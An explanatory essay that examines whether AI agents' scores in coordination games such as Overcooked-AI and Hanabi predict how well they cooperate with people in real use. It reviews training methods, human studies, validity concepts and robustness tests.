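# Do Coordination Games Such as Overcooked Predict How Well AI Cooperates with People in Real Use?

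## The games and how AI agents are tested in them

A coordination game is a task in which the players share a goal and each player's best action depends on what the others do, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase. In AI research, the term usually means a simple video game or card game that a person and a program play together for a joint score. Researchers use these games to test whether an AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions step by step) can cooperate with people. The most common are a grid-world version of the video game *Overcooked* and the card game Hanabi.

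Coordination games appeal to researchers partly because they have fixed rules, end on time and produce a numerical score, and volunteers can play them in a web browser. Most AI benchmarks measure what a system can do by itself, as McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) point out in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, and few measure how well it works with a person. Games help fill that gap. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Whether an agent that scores well would also be a good partner in deployment, meaning use by people for their own purposes outside a study, is a separate question, and answering it requires some knowledge of what happens in the games.

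### Overcooked and Hanabi

In the commercial game Overcooked, players control chefs who cook and serve dishes against the clock. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a research version, Overcooked-AI, in which the only dish is onion soup. The kitchen is a small grid. At each time step, a cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with the square in front, which can mean picking something up, putting it down or serving it.

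In each round, one cook takes an onion from a dispenser, carries it to a pot and drops it in. The pot needs three onions and a cook can hold only one thing at a time, so one cook makes three trips or the two share them. The soup then takes 20 timesteps to cook. Good partners use this time, for instance by having one cook fetch a dish while the other starts on a second pot. When the soup is ready, the cook with the dish collects it and carries it to the serving area. Both players receive 20 points for the delivery, regardless of who made it. Only deliveries count towards the result, which is the total number of points when time runs out, after 400 timesteps in Carroll and colleagues' experiments.

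Two cooks can fail by bumping into each other, or by making plans that don't fit together (both fetch a dish, nobody fetches an onion). Carroll and colleagues drew five layouts, or kitchen maps, to provoke these failures in different mixtures:

- *Cramped Room* is a small shared space in which the cooks collide very easily.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a separate room. One room is handy for filling pots and the other for delivering soup, so the best plan is for each cook to do the job that the room favours.
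- *Coordination Ring* is a loop. Both cooks can go clockwise or both anticlockwise, but one of each means a collision.
- *Forced Coordination* puts the ingredients and dishes on one side of a counter and the pots and serving area on the other. Neither cook can serve anything alone.
- *Counter Circuit* is a longer loop around a central counter. A cook can do the whole job alone by walking around it, though passing onions across the counter is quicker.

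Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to build five stacks, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team regains mostly by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero, and a perfect game scores 25. By Bard and colleagues' count, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the number of the 25 cards it needs to play. Players, including beginners in their first game, therefore infer more from a hint than the colour or number named.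 For example, if someone uses a scarce token to point out a single red card, its holder can reasonably guess that it is safe to play now.

### Self-play and private conventions

The easiest way to train an agent for a two-player game is self-play, in which copies of the agent play both sides and a learning algorithm adjusts them to score higher. Self-play produced superhuman chess and Go programs that also played well against humans they had never met. Carroll and colleagues explain why this success doesn't carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain when a real opponent makes a mistake. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the players share a score, so an unexpected move by the partner hurts both. The agent aims for a shared score of 8, but the human does something else and they get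 1.

A second problem arises even when nobody makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They get a point if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. Two copies of an agent that train together will eventually match by luck, get rewarded, and settle on that lever, with a perfect score from then on. Another pair, trained separately, will settle on some other lever, so an agent from one pair will usually get nothing when playing with an agent from the other. If one of the ten levers gives only 0.9 points, it is the best choice for strangers, because it is the only one they can both single out; a random choice among the other nine would score about 0.11 on average. Agents trained through self-play never settle on it, because partners who train together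 can get a full point by agreeing on another lever.

The choice of lever is a private convention, an arbitrary habit that works because the partner happens to share it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which robots meet head-on. Each training run settles at random on swerving left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

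To detect private conventions, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately. Write $J(A_1, B_2)$ for the average score when an agent from training run $A$ takes the first seat and one from run $B$ takes the second. The cross-play score of the two runs is then

$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)\right],$$

and the self-play score is the same formula with $A$ in both places. The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score shows how much of an agent's success depends on having a familiar partner. A small gap is what researchers hope for under the name of zero-shot coordination: cooperating well with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. (Some theorists use the term more narrowly, for partners that trained separately but by the same method.)

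Agents can score far lower with one another than with copies of themselves. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by one leading method, varying only the network design and the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. One agent used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second".

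Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, relabels the colours at random and differently for each player during training, so that a code tied to one particular colour no longer works. They then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent (counting cards already played when a team ran out of lives). The self-play agent in this test was stronger than those that scored 2.52. It had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, yet it still did badly with people. A good cross-play score is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent will play well with humans, though a poor score is a good reason to expect trouble.

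Cross-play does seem to be a fair test of how well agents cooperate with other separately trained agents. Researchers usually train the agents by running one team's code with several seeds, which doesn't show whether they could cooperate with agents from another team's code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this for the other-play method in the game Yokai. They built 11 working variants of the code, and agents from different variants scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same variant. The study covered only one method and one game, and all the players were programs.

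### Training for strangers

The obvious fix for an agent that has trained only with itself is to train it with a different partner, and the simplest candidate is an imitation of a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked, with 12 to 17 usable games per layout. They used half of the recordings to train a model to predict what a human player would do in each situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. They then trained an agent to play with this model by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by the score). They trained a second imitation on the other half of the recordings and kept it for testing. This second model is a human proxy, a stand-in for a person that costs nothing to run. Much of the field now relies on human proxies between human studies, but how well they stand in for people is a separate question.

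The agent trained with the imitation did much better with the proxy than self-play agents did. With 60 real people, its advantage was smaller. It did better than the self-play agents on three layouts and about equally well on two. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and would wait for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

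Recording people is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided it with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different seed so that each would settle into its own conventions. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a finished snapshot of every agent. Then they froze the snapshots and trained a new agent to score as well as it could with all of them. Because its partners were frozen, the new agent had to adapt to them. When the researchers left out the early snapshots, deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7.

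They tested the result on 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games across the five layouts with a shuffled sequence of partners. Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soup with people than either self-play or an agent trained with a model that imitates people, and people also preferred it as a partner. Their preferences depended on more than the score. Two of the weaker agents delivered about the same amount with people, but people clearly preferred the one that had trained with the imitation model.

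Fictitious Co-Play is old by the standards of this field, but most later methods are variations on it that assemble the training partners more cleverly. Its weakness is that the training partners must include some that resemble the stranger the agent later meets. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, show how badly it can fail even in a very simple task. Four agents start in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, so there are 24 ways to assign the goals. Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play and 236 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues' own method, which produces varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states, scored 957 in cross-play.

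### The usual human study

Researchers now test these agents with people in a fairly standard way, and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. The researchers wanted training partners that would expose an agent's weaknesses, but a partner rewarded simply for making the team fail learns sabotage. They therefore first trained a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, on records of cooperative play by simulated agents. They then froze the model and had an adversary search the partners it could produce for those with the largest regret, defined as a partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent in training. Partners that play badly with everyone have low regret, so the search favours those that play well with copies of themselves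 but badly with the agent, which are the partners the agent needs to practise with.

The researchers recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person played one round with each of six agents (the new one and five rivals), in random order. The researchers chose two difficult layouts, Counter Circuit and a newer kitchen in which the cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes and have to settle on one. They recorded the scores and asked people to rate on a five-point scale whether the agent had adapted to them, whether it acted like a human and whether it was frustrating.

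On the two-ingredient layout, the new agent scored 38% higher than the previous best. On Counter Circuit, the two did not differ significantly, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to both scoring close to the maximum. The 38% is based on at most 40 rounds per agent. They report p-values as small as 10<sup>-181</sup>. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good, and it is hard to see how 40 people playing one round with each agent could produce one so small. Presumably the test counted something smaller than a person as an independent observation. The 38% could still be right, but the p-values are not a useful guide to how certain it is.

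Other studies differ more in their numbers than in their design. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) is an exception because most of its participants took part in person and some played in teams of two humans and one AI.

| Study | People | What each person played |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60, online | Five layouts with a single agent, 400 timesteps each |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114, online | 20 games of one minute, with changing agents |
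| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40, online | Six rounds, one per agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73, online | Six games of 200 timesteps, one per agent |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | 30, mostly in person | Nine games (three layouts with each of three agents), about an hour in all |

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used longer games of four minutes, partly to give the agents time to adapt within a game, and added questions about workload and trust. Even in the hour-long sessions, nobody spent more than about twenty minutes with any one agent. A working partnership lasts for weeks or years, long enough for people to learn what the partner is bad at and plan around it. Some of that learning happens within minutes. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people worked out which route a self-play agent kept taking and got out of its way, which raised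 the team's score. A score with a human partner therefore partly measures how accommodating the human is.

Players also cannot talk freely in these games. None of the six actions in Overcooked-AI sends a message, so a person who wants the agent to stop hogging the top pot has no way to tell it. Hanabi limits communication on purpose, because that is what makes the game difficult.

Participants have little at stake in these games. Strouse and colleagues, who did more than most to raise the stakes, paid ten cents for each dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 soups per person, so a bad partner cost a participant only a small amount of money. The goal is also set in advance, because the scoring rule rewards both players for serving soup. Strouse and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their agents collaborate on one known task and do not work out what a person wants.

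Perhaps the largest omission is the participant's choice of whether and how to use the agent. The experimenter assigns the partner, often without saying which agent it is. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, people had a tutorial and 60 seconds of practice, then played without being told which agent they had. A participant who dislikes the agent can give it a low rating, but cannot switch it off, hand it only the easy half of the job or cook alone. Carroll and colleagues saw many games in which the human ignored the soup and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out where it would break. They excluded these games from the main analysis, along with broken recordings. Including those games, their agent's lead over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = .06). Excluding them is reasonable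 if the aim is to compare training methods, but a deployed system would also have to deal with people who behave this way.

### What the developers say the games are for

Nearly all the papers in this literature present the games as a means to some wider use. Chaudhary and colleagues open with household robots and self-driving cars. Zhang and colleagues complain that people still do their own dishes despite huge progress in AI, and describe their work as a step toward a robot that can help many different people in different homes. Kang and colleagues mention assistive robotics and autonomous systems. In work on Hanabi, Bard and colleagues expect that techniques for reasoning about other players' beliefs will be crucial to collaboration with people more broadly. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, list healthcare decisions, shared control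 of vehicles, robotics and digital assistants as applications.

These statements are mostly weaker than they sound. Researchers typically argue in their introductions that real assistants will have to work with strangers and that current training methods are bad at this, then offer a game for measuring improvement. All of that could be true even if agents' ranking in the game were unrelated to their ranking in a real kitchen or car. Hu and colleagues caution that their results do not suggest other-play will work wherever AI has to cooperate with humans, and Strouse and colleagues ask for tests in other domains and tasks. *OvercookedV2* (2025) goes further and disputes that the original Overcooked meaningfully tests coordination with strangers. The introductions mention robots and cars, but Carroll and colleagues, Strouse and colleagues, and Chaudhary and colleagues all tested their agents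 only in games.

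## What it would mean for a game to predict deployment

A developer with a new Overcooked agent usually knows its average score with a few dozen people and how that compares with some rivals' scores. Someone who wants to use an agent in a real kitchen or car needs to know other things, such as how often it will succeed, whether it is the best one available, or whether a new training method is worth paying for. A game could help answer one of these questions and be useless for another, so "Do games predict deployment?" is too vague to answer.

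### Construct and external validity

AI researchers have borrowed most of their terms for this problem from psychology. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. People rarely doubt that a ruler measures length. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts rulers with AI benchmarks, which measure abstract qualities indirectly and without a definite unit. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it.

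Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, illustrate construct validity with a study from a Montreal hospital, where nurses gave patients a tour and some basic facts about their operation before surgery. The researchers then took ten measures of recovery, including the number of painkillers each patient used. Whether this shows that "patient education" promotes "recovery" is a question of construct validity. If only the facts helped, "patient education" is too broad a name for what worked. Their example for external validity is a preschool programme that improves the reading of poor African American children in Memphis, and the question is whether a similar programme would improve the maths of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. Dallas is no broader a category than Memphis, so the inference is from one particular case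 to another, as it is from a soup game to a real kitchen.

In Overcooked, the construct claim is that the number of soups reflects coordination, and the external claim is that an agent with a high score will also do well elsewhere. Either could be true without the other. An agent might coordinate very well, but only in ways that help with making soup. Or the score might mostly reflect how quickly an agent gets around obstacles, and still predict success elsewhere because agents that are good at this tend to be good at other tasks too.

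That last possibility is plausible. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. Rankings on benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability, which suggests that the benchmarks may not be measuring separate things. If the same is true of coordination games, a high score is evidence of an agent's general ability, but not specifically of its ability to cooperate.

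The most direct evidence would be a correlation between game scores and later success in use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this predictive criterion validity. Such a correlation would be useful even if nobody could explain it, but benchmark developers seldom provide evidence close to this. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles introducing language model benchmarks. About 53% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% made a comparison with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

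### Level, order and the effect of a change

A game might predict how well an agent will perform (it will succeed with 70% of users), how several agents will rank (this one will do better than that one), or what effect a change will have (training with more varied partners will help).

Researchers who work with driving simulators distinguish absolute from relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the road, and relative validity if the values differ but their order or the direction of effect is the same. In an early study, Blaauw found both kinds for drivers' control of speed but only relative validity for their control of lane position. Some researchers use a stricter definition of relative validity, and *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) also requires the differences between conditions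 to be the same size. The looser definition suits games better, because a point in Overcooked has no obvious equivalent in a real kitchen.

Klüver and colleagues add that the purpose of a study determines which kind it needs. A carmaker choosing when a safety system should intervene needs realistic values, whereas most experiments only compare conditions. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to use any AI agent needs to know how well the agents would perform, since even the best one available could be worse than none. Once it has decided to use one, their ranking matters more.

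A game can closely predict agents' success rates in deployment and still rank the agents in reverse order. Suppose it predicts rates of 62, 61, 60 and 59% for four agents whose actual rates are 59, 60, 61 and 62%, respectively. Every prediction is within three points of the actual rate, but the agent with the highest predicted rate performs worst in deployment.

A game can rank a varied group of agents correctly because some are much better than others, and still mislead a developer about small improvements. Predicting the effect of a single change means ranking just two agents, the old version and the new one, which may be close in ability. For example, a developer could teach an agent to time its trips to the 20 timesteps that a soup takes to cook, which would raise its score without making it more useful anywhere else. Conversely, a training method might help every agent both in the game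 and in use, even if the game ranks different companies' agents poorly for other reasons.

Economists have had a similar argument about laboratory experiments. In *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue that most experiments only need to get the direction of an effect right, and that critics too often judge them by its size. They point out that the size of an effect in a field experiment may not carry over to other settings either. In one, a charity's donations rose nearly sixfold when the seed money announced at the start went from 10% to 67% of the target, but few people would expect the same rise in every other campaign.

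To show what each kind of prediction requires, they use a general formula for an outcome $Y$:

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N).$$

Here $X_1$ is the factor the experimenter changes, and the other $X$s are everything else that affects the outcome $Y$. The size of an effect carries over only if the effect of $X_1$ does not depend on the other factors and each extra unit of $X_1$ has the same effect as the last. For just the direction to carry over, $Y$ only has to keep rising or keep falling as $X_1$ rises, and the other factors must not reverse that direction.

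Suppose how well an AI cooperates with people in a workplace is $Y = X_1X_2$, where $X_1$ is the amount of training with varied partners and $X_2$ is how much the workplace rewards adapting to one's partner. More training helps wherever $X_2$ is positive, and it helps more where $X_2$ is larger. If everyone follows one drilled routine and an agent that keeps adapting gets in the way, $X_2$ is negative and more training makes cooperation worse.

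Reversals like this do occur with human subjects, so the direction of an effect, though easier to predict than its size, isn't certain. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* compared laboratory and field results in 217 cases and found that the reliability of laboratory results varied a lot by subfield. Results from industrial and organisational psychology predicted field results best, and effects from social psychology changed sign most often.

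The reasons for a gap between laboratory and field can also be separated. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, writes the gap in a treatment's average effect as a sum:

$$\tau^{lab} - \tau^{\circ} = \Delta_S + \Delta_E + \Delta_A + \Delta_P.$$

The left side is the effect in the laboratory minus the effect on the target population in its natural setting. If the treatment is replacing an old Overcooked agent with a new one, $\Delta_S$ is the part of the gap that comes from testing people other than those who will use the agent. $\Delta_E$ comes from the artificial environment, $\Delta_A$ from people's awareness that researchers are studying them, and $\Delta_P$ from the fact that only volunteers take part. These terms can have opposite signs, so a game's result could be right because its errors happen to cancel. Even a perfect field result is specific to its time and place.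 As List notes, a retailer that has measured an effect on its customers in Atlanta in 2026 would need to do more work before applying it to Phoenix in 2030.

### An example with four agents

Suppose that four agents have played a coordination game with people, and that two different workplaces then try all four. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Game score | Success with users, first workplace | Success with users, second workplace |
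|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 70% | 60% |
| B | 160 | 66% | 66% |
| C | 140 | 60% | 70% |
| D | 100 | 45% | 45% |

A common measure of whether two lists have the same order is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the agents from best to worst on each list, and let $d$ be the difference between an agent's two ranks. With $n$ agents and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is exactly reversed. In the first workplace every $d$ is zero, so $\rho = 1$. The game has relative validity there in the looser sense but not the stricter one, because A's 20-point lead over B in the game corresponds to a lead of four percentage points with users, while B's 20-point lead over C corresponds to six. Nobody could have worked out from a score of 180 that the success rate would be 70%.

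In the second workplace, A falls from first to third, C rises from third to first, and B and D stay where they are. The differences are −2, 0, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8. Therefore

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{4 \times 15} = 0.2.$$

A buyer who goes by the game score chooses A and gets 60% success when 70% was available, a loss of ten percentage points.

The game still has some value in the second workplace because it correctly ranks D last. It gets all three comparisons involving D right, but all three among A, B and C wrong. That would be enough for someone who only wants to weed out bad agents, but not for most research on training methods, where the comparison that matters is between a new agent and the previous best.

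The correlation also doesn't determine how much a wrong choice costs. If the game had merely swapped the top two agents, $\rho$ would be 0.8 and the buyer would lose four points. If it had swapped the bottom two, $\rho$ would again be 0.8 and the buyer would lose nothing. (Four agents are in any case far too few to estimate a correlation with any precision.)

### The argument from game to deployment

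Without direct evidence of how game scores relate to success in use, people who expect a game result to carry over have to rely on an argument. Developers rarely spell it out, but it would go roughly like this:

1. A high score in the game shows skill at coordinating.
2. The skill carries over to other tasks.
3. The partners used in testing respond as people do.
4. People in a game behave as they do outside it.
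5. What the game leaves out does not change which agent is better.

Therefore, the better agent in the game is the better partner in deployment.

Each premise could fail while the other four hold. In a warehouse, for example, a person might pack orders while an agent steers the cart that brings the items. Even if agent A has beaten agent B in Overcooked, B could be the better partner in the warehouse for at least five reasons.

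Perhaps A won by making soup alone, so efficiently that its partner hardly mattered. Its score would then reflect little coordination. In the warehouse, A can't pack, so it has to work with someone (premise 1).

Alternatively, A did coordinate, by learning that a cook who stands near a pot with an empty dish is about to serve. This is a real skill, and it worked with real people. But it consists of knowing what certain positions in the game's kitchen mean, which doesn't help in a warehouse (premise 2).

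Premise 3 fails if A learned to push through narrow passages and the developers tested it with a human proxy that always steps aside. Real people, in the game or out of it, sometimes don't step aside, and then the cart and the packer block each other.

For premise 4, suppose that the developers used real players, who were curious about A and happily followed its lead for five minutes. At work, the same people have their own way of packing and don't want to follow a cart. B suits them better because it adapts to whatever its partner is doing.

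Finally, the game may not have let players talk. B can follow a spoken request to bring the heavy items first and A can't, but scores from a game without speech wouldn't reflect that advantage (premise 5).

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to conflate. A human proxy learns from recordings of people playing the game, so at best it represents how people behave in the game. Applying results from the proxy to people at work also requires premise 4. Testing with real players removes the need for premise 3 but not for premise 4.

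Premise 5 assumes less than it may seem to. A real cart is slower and less reliable than a cook on a grid, which will lower both agents' success. If it lowers them about equally, A stays ahead and the premise holds. Predicting the level of success would require that nothing the game leaves out affects success at all, which is hard to believe of any game. Predicting the effect of a change requires that the missing factors not cancel or reverse the benefit, which is essentially Kessler and Vesterlund's condition for direction.

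If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold with a probability of $0.8^5$, or about 33%. A could still be the better partner if a premise failed. If it had a 50% chance of being better in that case, its overall chance would be about $0.33 + 0.67 \times 0.5$, or 66%. The 80% is made up and the premises are probably not independent, but the calculation illustrates how an argument built on several fairly plausible premises can give a rather weak prediction.

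### Psychological fidelity

A game may not have to resemble work to predict how well AI cooperates with people there, which is one reply to the obvious complaint that Overcooked doesn't look like anything people do at work. Passing onions over a counter looks nothing like handing instruments to a surgeon, but both may involve noticing what a partner is about to need. The degree to which a simulation presents the same cues and calls on the same mental processes as the real task is called psychological fidelity.

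In other fields, a more realistic simulation is not always more useful. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (Brydges, Hatala and colleagues, 2014) reports that several studies found no link between how closely a medical simulator resembles a patient and how well it teaches. In driving simulators, greater physical realism does not always make people drive more naturally. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that in laboratory experiments, the meaning people give to a situation matters more than its surface realism. By that standard, the players who ignored the soup to see where Carroll and colleagues' agent would break are more worrying than the cartoon kitchen. They apparently saw the agent as a toy to test, which a person with a job to finish probably wouldn't do.

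Bishop, Burgess and colleagues claim in *CHAOPT* that the commercial game *Overcooked! 2* has psychological fidelity. Its kitchens catch fire and change shape during play, which forces players to keep talking and renegotiating their roles, and the researchers compare this chaos to battlefields and emergency rooms. The pandemic cut their study down to nine pilot participants, all from the United States Air Force Academy. Seven played beside a human partner, one played with a human in another room, and only one played with an "autonomous" partner, which was really a member of the research team speaking through a voice changer.

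Bishop and colleagues conclude that the game meets the requirements of psychological fidelity for research on human-machine teams, but their data don't support this. The data show that scores and other measures differ between kitchens, and that players had a clearer sense of their roles after playing than before. Showing fidelity would require comparing the players' thinking with that of people doing a real job, and the study included no real job. The claim would also be hard to apply to Overcooked-AI, where players can't talk and there are no fires.

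Convincing evidence that a game makes people think as they do at work would support premise 4, but it would not be evidence that the agent's skill carries over. An agent can respond well to a person's natural behaviour in the game by relying on cues that exist only there.

### Games that test a theory

Some games may not need to predict anything about deployment. The psychologist Mook made the general case for this in 1983, defending what he called external invalidity. He argued that many experiments test what a theory implies should happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does, and that the artificiality of the laboratory is no objection to them.

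Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, goes further and argues that resemblance can make a test worse. Someone who finds a wet motorway might suspect rain or road cleaning. A wet street in the next town resembles the motorway more than a leaf does, but either could explain it. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are better evidence of rain, because a road cleaner is unlikely to have wet them.

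In AI, Hu and colleagues' lever game clearly shows how private conventions can make an agent fail with strangers, even though no one will deploy an agent to pull one of ten levers. A more realistic task would have added other reasons for failure and made this one harder to see.

Researchers disagree about how far this excuses a game from having to generalise. The economist Colin Camerer argues that if an experiment aims to understand general principles, it doesn't matter whether its results carry over to any particular setting. Kessler and Vesterlund reply that a principle is general only if it also applies in other settings with similar features, so the direction of the result should carry over even if its size doesn't. Their reply seems right. Shadish and colleagues do allow that an effect that holds in very few settings can be valuable, but its value then lies in supporting a theory that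 people go on to apply elsewhere.

This works well with the lever game. The theory is that self-play produces private conventions wherever several conventions would serve equally well. If carts in a warehouse could pass on the left or the right, one can therefore expect trouble from an agent trained only with itself. The forecast depends on the theory and a fact about the warehouse, and it doesn't require lever scores to resemble warehouse scores. A claim that one Overcooked agent scores 38% higher than another can't be used this way unless a theory explains the difference and identifies where else its cause would operate. Without such a theory, anyone who uses the claim to choose an agent for real work must rely on the five premises.

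## Whether a high score shows coordination

Pairs in Overcooked score points by delivering soup, and coordination is only one of the things that affect how much they deliver. A pair with compatible plans can still score badly if one cook gets stuck when it finds a plate in an odd place, and a pair can score well when one cook does nearly all the work. Researchers have found problems of both kinds, so the first premise, that a high score shows skill at coordinating, is less obvious than it seems.

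### Getting lost in unfamiliar positions

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues started by playing with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout, an agent could stop making progress if the person left plates on several counters. It would stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, although it could still carry out every step needed to make soup.

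An agent can score lower with strangers than with copies of itself for several reasons. Some training runs produce weak agents, which lower the score of any team they join. Two agents may have incompatible conventions, like the pairs that settled on different levers. An agent may also play well only from positions it met in training, and a partner with slightly different timing can lead it into unfamiliar ones. Gessler and colleagues regard only incompatible conventions as a true coordination challenge.

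They use a toy problem, the Button Game, to show how easily the other causes pass for it. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, and the pet determines which of them lights up. If Alice presses button $a$ (counting from zero), the bulb that lights up is number

$$2a + p,$$

where $p$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet, and the pair gains 10 points if the guess is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Even numbers always mean cat and odd numbers always mean dog, whichever button Alice presses, so the two have nothing to agree on. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the pairs succeeded with their own partners and failed with the others'. Each Bob had learned only the bulbs for the buttons that its own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly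 with everyone.

To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by ordinary self-play, and another ten as follows:

1. The ten agents play games in every possible pairing, and the researchers save every tenth position in a buffer.
2. Each agent trains with copies of itself, as usual, except that every game starts from a position drawn at random from the buffer.
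3. The researchers then empty the buffer and start again, for ten rounds in all.

Both groups trained for the same number of timesteps. Two different agents never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention by practising with each other. These are the average scores:

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
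|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(One gap is off by a point because of rounding.)

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with new partners come from unfamiliar positions, and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The first conclusion fits Forced Coordination very well and Counter Circuit fairly well. It fits Coordination Ring less well, since 60% of the gap remained there.

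The gap is a slightly misleading measure there, because both scores went up. Cross-play more than doubled, to only 16 points below the old self-play score. Self-play also rose, because some agents found a faster strategy worth around 300 points. A mixture of fast and slow agents doesn't fully explain the remaining 71-point gap. Suppose five agents scored 313 with copies of themselves and five scored 225, which roughly reproduces the reported average and spread. If every mixed pair did only as well as its slower member, the cross-play average would be about 245. The actual average was 198, so something else was lowering the scores. Incompatible habits about which way to go round the loop are a likely cause.

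The test also doesn't show that these agents would be good partners for strangers. The saved positions came from games among the same ten agents that later took the test, so each agent had practised in positions its future partners tended to produce. That is fine for diagnosing why ordinary agents fail, but a person or an agent from another laboratory would lead the game into positions that were never in the buffer.

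If the diagnosis is mostly right, two agents' Overcooked scores may differ largely because one agent copes better with surprises. This is useful in a partner, since people are unpredictable. But an agent can cope well with surprises without being able to work out what its partner is trying to do, and many real tasks require that ability.

### Testing one situation at a time

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) had already noticed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that Overcooked agents were fragile. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check that a program handles particular unusual inputs. Their tests put an agent in a situation with an obviously right response. For example, if the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying soup, the agent should move. If the partner has stopped playing, the agent should take over the partner's work,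 which requires remembering that the partner hasn't moved for a while.

No agent trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. A planning program that the researchers designed by hand passed 86% of the tests about unusual positions and 95% of those about unusual partners, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard.

Knott and colleagues also tried starting training games from varied positions, which they took from recordings of human play. The agents then did better on the tests, but their average score with simulated partners stayed flat or fell. A developer looking only at the average would have thrown away a change that made the agents more reliable. (Gessler and colleagues' varied starts did raise scores with strangers. One possible reason is that their positions came from games with the very partners used in the test.)

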